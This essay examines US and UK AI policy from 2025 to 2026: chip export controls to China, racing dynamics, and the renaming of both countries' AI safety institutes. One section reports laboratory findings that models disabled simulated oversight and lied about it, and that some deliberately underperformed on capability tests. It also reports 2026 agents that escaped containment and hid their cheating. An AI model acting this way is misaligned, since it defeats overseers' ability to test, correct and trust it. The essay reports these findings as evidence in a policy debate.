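Total processing performance multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000, so it remains excluded. The volume cap allows one H200 for China for every two sold in the US. Because American customers also buy Blackwell chips, their advantage in total computing power should be larger than two to one.

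The rule is an attempt to achieve both kinds of dominance at once, and it produced few sales at first. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026. Sales then rose, and in the third quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. By November it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). American caution doesn't seem to have been the only thing limiting sales, since the head of the export-control office had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

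Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap. Sellers and data centres must check whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, owns or controls their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, though companies with sales under way had 90 days to get the licences, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

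Lutnick's Commerce Department published the rule, but the text attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, took this unusual wording as a sign that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Days earlier, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) had cited sources who said that Trump approved restrictions three times while Lutnick held them up.

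Trump declined to choose, telling reporters on the day of the rule that there were "two different views" and that "you can't say either is wrong or right", as Waldvogel and colleagues reported. His meeting with Xi in Shenzhen three days later did not resolve the dispute over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Huang had resigned that month over his personal links to Megaspeed's former head, and Trump then helped him get his job back. Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026) treats his return as another sign of the split.

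Congress may settle part of the question. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want to include in the annual defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three of them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. None of the three was law in early December, so H200-class chips could still be legally exported case by case, though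 Nvidia was no longer selling them.

### Exports, data centres and the Genesis Mission

The government's main tool for winning market share is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers: chips, data-centre equipment and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications in areas such as health care or farming. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and federal agencies can then offer loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and diplomatic backing. The idea is that a government that buys the whole package from America is less likely to buy from China.

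Participants still have to obey the export controls, so the programme faces the same conflict as the China trade. Indonesia or Brazil might be a good customer for an American package, but since November the government has also suspected that chips may be diverted there. Sacks told an audience in 2025 that Americans must keep advanced chips from their adversaries but "also have to care about market share".

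Trump signed a separate order the same day, Executive Order 14318, to speed up permits for data centres. It covers sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and it directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, open federal land to developers and offer financial help. The order revoked one on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six days before leaving office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Biden had also wanted data centres on federal land, but with conditions about clean energy.

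The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, uses AI for scientific research. The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train specialised models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But it aims to speed up work in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, so it shares little with the commission's proposed race to general intelligence beyond that comparison. The usual measures of dominance, such as market share and chatbot rankings, also fit it poorly because they would not capture a discovery about fusion.

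### How large is the American lead?

Sacks put the US lead over China at about six months in models, two years in chips and five years in chipmaking equipment, according to Shortform's summary of a January 2026 podcast. These estimates come from an official with a policy position to defend, but it is plausible that the lead is smallest in models and largest in equipment. The equipment lead also depends on allies, as the MATCH Act's focus on Dutch and Japanese firms shows.

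The US lead in models soon looked smaller. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading American systems on several benchmarks and took first place on Frontend Code Arena, a platform that compares models' programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). These results show that an average lead of six months can vanish on particular tasks, though they don't show that Kimi K3 is better overall.

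Sacks called the result "concerning" and used it to argue for a hands-off approach to regulation. The argument is weak, because federal safety rules can hardly explain why China caught up when the US government had dropped its only mandatory reporting requirement for frontier developers a year and a half earlier. Chinese firms could still rent American chips abroad, and they are skilled at getting more out of less computing power, which shortages encourage. Each of these factors explains China's progress at least as well.

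The American advantage is clearest in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it tracked, compared with about 15% for China. Nvidia's position in China has weakened, from almost the whole market to a forecast that includes no licensed Hopper sales. By late 2026 the United States was far ahead in computing power, narrowly ahead in models, and losing the one large market where Lutnick had hoped to create dependence.

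### Is leading a safety policy?

Supporters of dominance have a serious argument that it also makes AI safer. If somebody is going to build very powerful AI, the leading country will encounter each dangerous ability first and can prepare its defences before rivals or criminals have the same tools. It can also attach conditions to what it sells, such as the January chip rule's requirement to screen remote users. A lead also gives its developers time for safety checks. If American models are six months ahead, the 30-day government review in Executive Order 14409 uses only about a sixth of that lead, while a country level with its rival or behind it has no margin for such a delay.

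Amodei took a similar position after the Paris summit. But the argument only works if the leader gives up some of its lead to work on safety. Officials who think every month of delay helps China will never consider the lead large enough to do that.

The AI race makes this worse because it has no finish line. The United States could slow down after the Moon landing, but it has to defend market share every year, and a lead in models lasts only until the next release. Axios noted that people who invoke the race with China rarely describe its finish line. Without one, the promised time for safety can be postponed indefinitely. People who called for a slowdown in 2026 faced the same difficulty.

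Racing also rewards teams for taking fewer precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

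Suppose two teams know each other's strength, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the team behind will give up all its precautions to catch up. The leader can then take precautions of only *s = d* without falling behind. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of a safe outcome is 30%. If the teams are less hostile, the one behind has less reason to gamble. Hostility, *e*, ranges from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is worth nothing. The leader can now take precautions of *s = d/e*, up to a maximum of 1, so halving hostility from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a safe outcome from 30% to 60%.

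The model partly supports the case for dominance, since a longer lead makes the outcome safer. But hostility matters just as much, and a government increases it by describing the race as one in which either America or China will dominate. Competitive pressure also affects priorities. Hegseth wrote in his strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose goals don't quite match what people intend.

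The national lead is also hard to use as time for safety because no single company controls it. Sacks was pleased to have five American developers "vigorously competing", and each of them has to worry about the other four. A company that delays a model for six months may still be ahead of China but will probably have fallen behind its American competitors. Using the country's lead for testing would take a rule or an agreement that covers all five companies.

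## Why the two governments renamed their AI institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States kept their AI safety institutes, the public bodies best placed to test the leading companies' models, but dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and the United States followed on 3 June. British ministers justified the change by citing national security and crime. American officials talked more about standards, foreign competition and their distrust of what "safety" had come to mean under Biden.

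### Peter Kyle's announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He began with economic growth, rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and hoping that AI would end a decade of stagnation (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). But he said businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so the government had to reduce the risks first. Macron had given Vance much the same answer in Paris, except that Macron wanted rules and Kyle was offering research.

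Kyle said that state-sponsored hackers were already using AI to write malicious code, and that criminals had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call. He also reported that the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had found models performing at the level of people with doctorates on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. These results are good evidence for his view that the institute had been doing security work all along.

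Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but he gave no evidence of what people expected. Ten days later, he repeated the point in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, referring to "public expectations" (Kyle, 2025). In a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, he instead said the name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

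The institute would work more closely with several parts of the state:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, would help it assess scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses.
- The National Cyber Security Centre would contribute its knowledge of cyber-attacks.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider national security community would also be partners.
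- The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, would do joint research with a new criminal misuse team inside the institute.

The criminal misuse team would study fraud and child sexual abuse, among other crimes. Kyle said reports of AI-generated abuse images had quadrupled in a year, and the government was already planning to ban the possession of AI tools optimised to make them. The team added to the institute's work but also drew some attention away from the most advanced models, since a criminal doesn't need one to make a fake video. The institute could already study narrow systems with a high potential for harm under its 2023 founding paper, though.

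Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly released. He praised American companies for taking security seriously but did not exempt their models from testing. The British version of security was therefore more about the hazards of AI models than the word suggests, because it covered dangerous American models too.

He said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. In 2023 the UK government had promised that the institute would make its work "available to the world", but qualified this by saying it would share findings where appropriate.

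### How much of the British work changed

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that its focus had been on security from the start. But officials wrote in the same press release that national security and protection from crime would become "founding principles" of Britain's approach from that day. They also called the announcement a reset, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's statement that the work would not change.

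The claim of continuity is accurate for most of the old programme but wrong about bias. The founding paper's plans to test safeguards and to check whether AI models could help people with weapons and hacking clearly carried over. The paper also prioritised effects on society, including privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the UK government had suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias.

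The institute had acted on its plan to study bias by inviting applications for research grants on subjects such as bias in transport and emergency services, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

Kyle defended the exclusion of bias by saying that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians". What counts as unfair discrimination is often a political question, and a small technical team has good reason to avoid it. But some work on bias is ordinary measurement. A tester can give a model the same job application under two names and compare the scores, and a minister can then decide what to do about any difference.

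In his letter, Kyle said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop technical and social remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. He did not say either would test frontier models before release. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

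The exclusion of "freedom of speech" is odder, because the founding paper does not mention free speech. The closest topics it covers are disinformation campaigns and persuasion. Kyle ruled out something the institute had never said it would do, three days after Vance had attacked European laws against misinformation. The most likely explanation is that he wanted to reassure people, including some in Washington, who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship. Meyer went further and saw Britain "falling into lockstep" with Trump, which fits the timing but not Kyle's instruction to test American models.

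The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Amodei signed on 13 February, sets out plans to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue joint research on security risks through the institute. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force. It shows how close the two goals had become in practice, since the department that hoped to use Anthropic's products also housed the team that tested them.

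### Risks from "the models themselves"

Kyle's press release and his Munich remarks differ most on loss of control, which the press release does not mention. In Munich, he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and he warned that new risks would come from agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. He said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", a warning at least as strong as anything ministers had signed at Bletchley.

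Kyle used milder language when he wrote to Parliament. In both the letter and the written statement, he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and he said the country must not ignore these risks. But he left out the word "catastrophic" and the reference to human control, and neither document includes loss of control in its main list of risks.

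This explains some of the confusion about what Britain had done. Meyer's article first appeared just after midnight in London, before Kyle spoke. It quoted the press release and concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". Anyone who had only the press release would have thought the same. But the AI Security Institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas.

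Loss of control does not fit easily under "security" as specialists use the word. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the usual distinction between unintentional failures, which belong to safety, and deliberate attacks, which belong to security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) discusses the problems of having a single Chinese word for both ideas, and uses the British renaming as its example of why the difference matters. If security requires an attacker, an AI system that escapes its operators' control through a design fault is outside the British institute's subject.

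Kyle was using a looser definition. In Munich he spoke of risks to the British people, their way of life and the country's stability, so in his usage a risk counts as a security matter if it is severe, whoever or whatever causes it. He was talking about protecting the country, whereas the 2023 founding paper had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, warns that a change in the meaning of AI security also changes what people are trying to protect.

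### Howard Lutnick's statement in Washington

On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to give the American institute that name within days, which would have kept "safety" in the title. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said the institute would have largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

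Five days later Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. His main explanation, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would no longer be limited by these standards.

That is a strange description of the US institute, which tested models by voluntary agreement and had no power to regulate or censor anyone. Lutnick then promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Writing the next day, Paulo Carvão of Harvard called the wording somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick freed companies from national security standards and then held them to those standards (Carvão, 2025). On a charitable reading, Lutnick objected to rules for which security was only a pretext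 and wanted to keep genuine security standards.

The institute would remain inside NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact with the federal government for testing and joint research. OpenAI had proposed a similar role for it in March, as a single "front door" to government, according to Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*.

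The institute would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He didn't define "demonstrable", but it almost certainly includes harms that haven't happened yet, since the point of testing a model for help with biological weapons is to act before anyone uses one. If it means any danger that testers can show in an experiment, it would also cover loss of control, such as a model copying itself without permission or deceiving its operators, though Lutnick never mentions this.

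His predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had been much more direct. At the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes in November 2024, she said some experts feared AI could "go off the rails and lead to our extinction" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*).

Two of the institute's six duties concerned foreign rivals. One was to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. The other was to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider trigger harmful behaviour. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has similarly argued that the government should not only evaluate private products but also counter what dangerous enemies can do with frontier AI.

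This work has an obvious security purpose, because an American company that builds on a Chinese model needs to know what is in it. But Lutnick limited the search for "covert, malicious behavior" to adversaries' systems. An American model can accidentally acquire a tendency to deceive people, so someone who holds the hazard frame would want the same test for both. Elsewhere in his statement, Lutnick promises to find "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems developed in the United States and abroad, so he did not exclude American models from scrutiny altogether.

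The US institute would continue its old work of developing guidance on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. It would also represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

These were the clearest additions, and they serve dominance rather than security. A measurement agency needs other countries to trust its results, which is harder when it also has to argue against their laws. The Biden administration also had a preference about who wrote the rules. When the U.S. Department of Commerce published the institute's strategy in 2024, it wanted societies that upheld "human rights, safety, and trust" to write them together. In 2025 the department hoped the United States alone would lead.

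Lutnick described the change more simply that evening at a gala in Washington. He said the institute would be a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He then said that allies could invest in data centres but only American companies would operate them.

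### Kratsios on safety and measurement

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the change more fully in July. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said that no one could really define safety, and that some people used the word to mean diversity and discrimination while others meant chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

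The British government had in fact published a definition, but it was so broad that it supports his complaint. He was less convincing about what the American institute had done. At CSIS he said Biden's officials had set it up to evaluate diversity-related and other risks. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he had complained six days earlier that they "hijacked" NIST to run "x-risk evals", meaning tests for threats to human existence. The institute could have run both kinds of evaluation, but the two objections are very different.

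He argued for work on measurement, which is NIST's traditional job. At present, he said, a biology specialist may have to test a model by hand, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. That gives some information, but the results depend on the specialist and the method doesn't scale easily. If the institute could work out how to measure models reliably, companies and other countries could run comparable tests themselves. A bank, for example, could check whether a model leaked its customers' data.

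Kratsios wanted the government to keep working on severe risks. He called this work "critically important" and thought the national laboratories had the right experts for it, but he opposed letting existential risk drive all AI policy. His preference for standards over testing is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, in which three of the six duties include leading evaluations. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded in June that the institute's main role was "more or less the same".

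### The old and new remits compared

The table compares each institute's remit before 2025 with what ministers and officials said when they renamed it. "Unsaid" means they did not explicitly say whether the subject was kept or dropped.

| Subject | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyber-attacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept in Kyle's speech; vaguer in his letter and written statement; absent from the press release | Unsaid |
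| Bias | Dropped; other programmes to handle it | Unsaid |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added, with a new team | Unsaid |
| Foreign models | Made explicit: models from any country | Added: rivals' abilities, hidden flaws and the spread of their systems |
| Technical standards | Unsaid | Kept as voluntary; American dominance added |
| Foreign regulation | No stated role before or after | Added: guard against burdensome rules |
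| Test results | Shared with allies rather than the public | Publication unsaid |
| Power to stop a release | None before or after | None before or after |

Lutnick also left out the institute's earlier job of working out how to authenticate AI-generated content. He didn't name nuclear or radiological weapons either, though the words "such as" in his list may cover them.

Both governments kept the same core work, testing whether AI could help people with weapons or hacking, and they had collaborated on it before. The White House's later *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain gave the institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and promised staff exchanges and joint work on measurement. The governments differed most on loss of control over AI, which Kyle discussed in a speech to defence ministers and Lutnick did not mention.

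### The case for a security label

Some people who worried about AI's dangers were fairly relaxed about the new names. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." The argument for actually welcoming the change is that security is a narrower subject than safety, easier to test and harder for politicians to abolish.

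A narrow remit has a practical advantage. Universities and charities can study whether a chatbot treats people unfairly, but they can't safely hold detailed knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. The British government made this argument in 2023, and Kratsios made it again in 2025. It makes sense for an institute with a limited number of scientists to put them on problems that nobody else can study.

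The claim about testing is weaker. Even Carvão and colleagues, who opposed the American change, accepted that a focus on security and operations was "well documented and measurable", though potentially narrow. But the subjects the governments kept were not always the easiest to measure. Bias is often easier to test for than help with biological weapons, because a model can answer every question in a biology test and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. Testers can also set tasks that require the abilities behind loss of control, and the founding paper named several of these, including deceiving operators and resisting intervention. Testability is therefore a reason to study specific abilities instead of "harm" in general, but not to leave out loss of control.

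The political argument for renaming depends on what "safety" had come to mean in Washington. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explained that some people had come to think the term included emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. It did not object to an American renaming, provided the institute kept studying faults in AI systems as well as their misuse. It compared studying only misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot but not the aeroplane.

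Some evidence suggests that the new label helped the US institute. Before its renaming, the institute had narrowly escaped deep cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that, after the renaming, Carson credited the institute's survival to support from both parties. At a hearing in January 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chairs the House research subcommittee, said he planned a bill to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). At the same hearing, Kratsios praised its replacement of the old safety institute.

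Democrats used the language of security too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* records that Senator Maria Cantwell wanted federal experts to lead the testing of frontier models to protect the country. In May 2026 Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on it, wrote jointly in The New York Times that AI posed immediate risks to national security. *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Currier, 2026) quotes the opening of their article.

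The institute might have survived without giving up the word "safety". The name officials were planning to use in late May still contained it, so at least some of them thought the word was acceptable. The support may also have come more from the models' growing abilities than from the new name.

Treating AI testing as a matter of national security created a risk for a civilian institute, because it gave intelligence agencies a strong claim to do the testing themselves, in secret. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the US institute as national security concerns grew. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the institute had to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026) defended the institute almost entirely in terms of security and American leadership, even though the White House was using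 the security argument to restrict it. He praised its public reports on flaws in Chinese models and wanted it to work alongside the National Security Agency and publish as much as possible.

In Britain the protection is even weaker, because no law established the institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that it exists by ministerial decision and that its mandate changed twice in 15 months. Kyle was able to rename it and drop bias from its work without a vote in Parliament, and a later technology secretary could drop loss of control the same way.

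## The objections: loss of control, social harms and militarisation

Critics of the turn to security made three separate complaints. Researchers who fear loss of control thought that a government focused on hostile actors might overlook AI systems that fail without any attack or misuse. People who work on discrimination and consumer harm said that no official body was responsible for their subjects any longer. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, warned that closer ties with defence would bring unreliable models into military use. These critics were not united, and some had welcomed the end of the old safety agenda.

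### Harm without an attacker

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out shortly before Vance spoke in Paris. It was the first full edition of a study that governments had agreed at Bletchley to support. Its 96 contributors sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. They classed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and unreliable answers, because all three can cause harm that no user intends. Officials who treat AI as a security issue focus mostly on malicious use.

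To find out whether a model could help a terrorist, testers pose as one, ask for dangerous instructions and judge how useful the answers are. That tells them little about what the model will do when a well-meaning engineer gives it a long task, access to the company's servers and permission to run code. The usual security measures, vetting users and guarding model weights, don't help much in that case either, because they are meant to stop outsiders and the model is already running inside the company that built it.

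*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for loss of control. A system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have enough access to do damage. A malicious person could supply the tendency, but the more common worry is misalignment, where a system acquires a goal that its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned, without anyone attacking it, to reach that place rather than the coin.

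When researchers told language models in laboratory tests to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would bring restrictions. A tester who sees only the user as a possible adversary would accept such a low score as accurate. This underperformance is probably the most serious problem for a security institute, because it makes all of its tests less reliable, including those for weapons and hacking.

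Bengio and colleagues qualified this evidence in February 2026, writing that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control and that models which misbehaved in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Some experts thought the danger implausible, while others took even human extinction seriously. At the launch, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until that year and now had some empirical support (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

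Bengio's language became much stronger after AI agents breached outside systems in 2026. By September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he was describing agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyber-attacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called such incidents a "preview" of losing control. They fall short of the irreversible loss that his report describes. But by his account the agents acted against instructions, a kind of failure that a search for hostile users would miss.

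Amodei's position shows that people who fear loss of control need not object to the word "security". In Anthropic's statement on the Paris summit, he listed "global security dangers" ranging from terrorists' use of AI to "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems". He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks from autonomy, hacking and weapons. He thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027. Reece (2025) quotes a later podcast in which Amodei predicted that some people at the summit would look like fools by then.

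The objection therefore has more force against Lutnick's statement than against Kyle's Munich speech, which used the word almost as broadly.

Bengio and Amodei disagree about the AI race. Amodei's first demand was that democracies lead in AI. Bengio told the Security Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. He wants treaties and guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Canada and Germany have given his non-profit, LawZero, CAN$300 million to build AI that is trustworthy by design.

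### Harms that people already suffer

When the UK institute opened, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted that promise with Kyle's decision to exclude bias from its work. Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. Kyle himself had argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact warned that if the government stopped examining what data companies use to train models, it would leave those choices to the most powerful internet platforms.

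There is also better evidence for these harms than for most of the dangers the two governments kept on their agendas. Bengio's 2025 report describes scams, biased outputs and privacy violations as well established. It lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was only gradually emerging. Lutnick asked the US institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a standard by which bias should have ranked above biological weapons.

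It matters that a government body tests for bias, because victims often can't detect it themselves. A job applicant whom a model marks down sees only a rejection, not how the model scored other applicants. Somebody with access to the model has to run the comparison and publish the result. Carvao (2025) made a related complaint about the US AI Safety Institute, whose renaming he saw as a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and competition.

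Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias in other programmes. The British institute had also done only modest work on bias, so critics lost mainly a promise of further work rather than a large research effort.

The same subjects then disappeared from the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition had separate chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and referred readers to a new United Nations scientific panel for the wider concerns. The independent writing team had full discretion over the content, although staff of the renamed UK institute ran the report's secretariat. The team kept chapters on loss of control and job losses and added one on risks to human autonomy, which a government concerned only with hostile states probably would not have chosen. Whatever the reason for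 the change, researchers who study algorithmic discrimination lost the chapter on their subject.

### Unreliable models in military hands

On the day Kyle announced the new name, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, took the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, just as large AI companies were moving into national security work. She argued that the models themselves are a security risk, because they have built-in cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give the models "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluators, insulated from partnerships with industry, while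 the government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the engineering argument behind this warning. In fields such as nuclear power, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular use. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also use four standard levels of reliability for safety functions. At the lowest level, a function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, at most once in 10,000.

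Governments have agreed no such limits for frontier models. Companies and public institutes instead run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do in general. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this unfavourably with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design against requirements for its use. A model's score on a set of puzzles can't establish that it is fit to help choose military targets, just as a general test of vehicles couldn't replace aircraft certification. Khlaaf and Myers West count the UK institute among the bodies that take the general approach. They also quote Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

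Bengio and colleagues support the claim about reliability, having found that no current technique can ensure the level that critical uses require. The inference from the British partnership to British military use is weaker, because Kyle did not ask the institute to clear models for the armed forces, and the institute was never meant to certify any system as safe.

The warning applies more to American policy, because Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models leaves very little time to show that a model is safe for even one military task.

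### The critics against one another

Almost everyone thought governments had missed an opportunity in February 2025, but they disagreed about what it was. Bengio and Amodei thought it was the chance to act on severe risks. MacCarthy, who also called it a missed opportunity, thought that the United States and Britain should have signed the Paris declaration because their signatures would have cemented "the marginalization of speculative AI risks". Tasioulas and colleagues regretted the lack of progress on global governance. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted Britain to create an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she complained that the renamed institute was still too concerned with "narrow AI risk".

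MacCarthy's belief that the Seoul summit had excluded almost every concern except AI safety was an exaggeration, since ministers there put innovation and inclusivity in the title of their statement. But it helps explain why some people who cared about discrimination did not regret the shift away from the safety agenda, which they thought had never paid much attention to their concerns.

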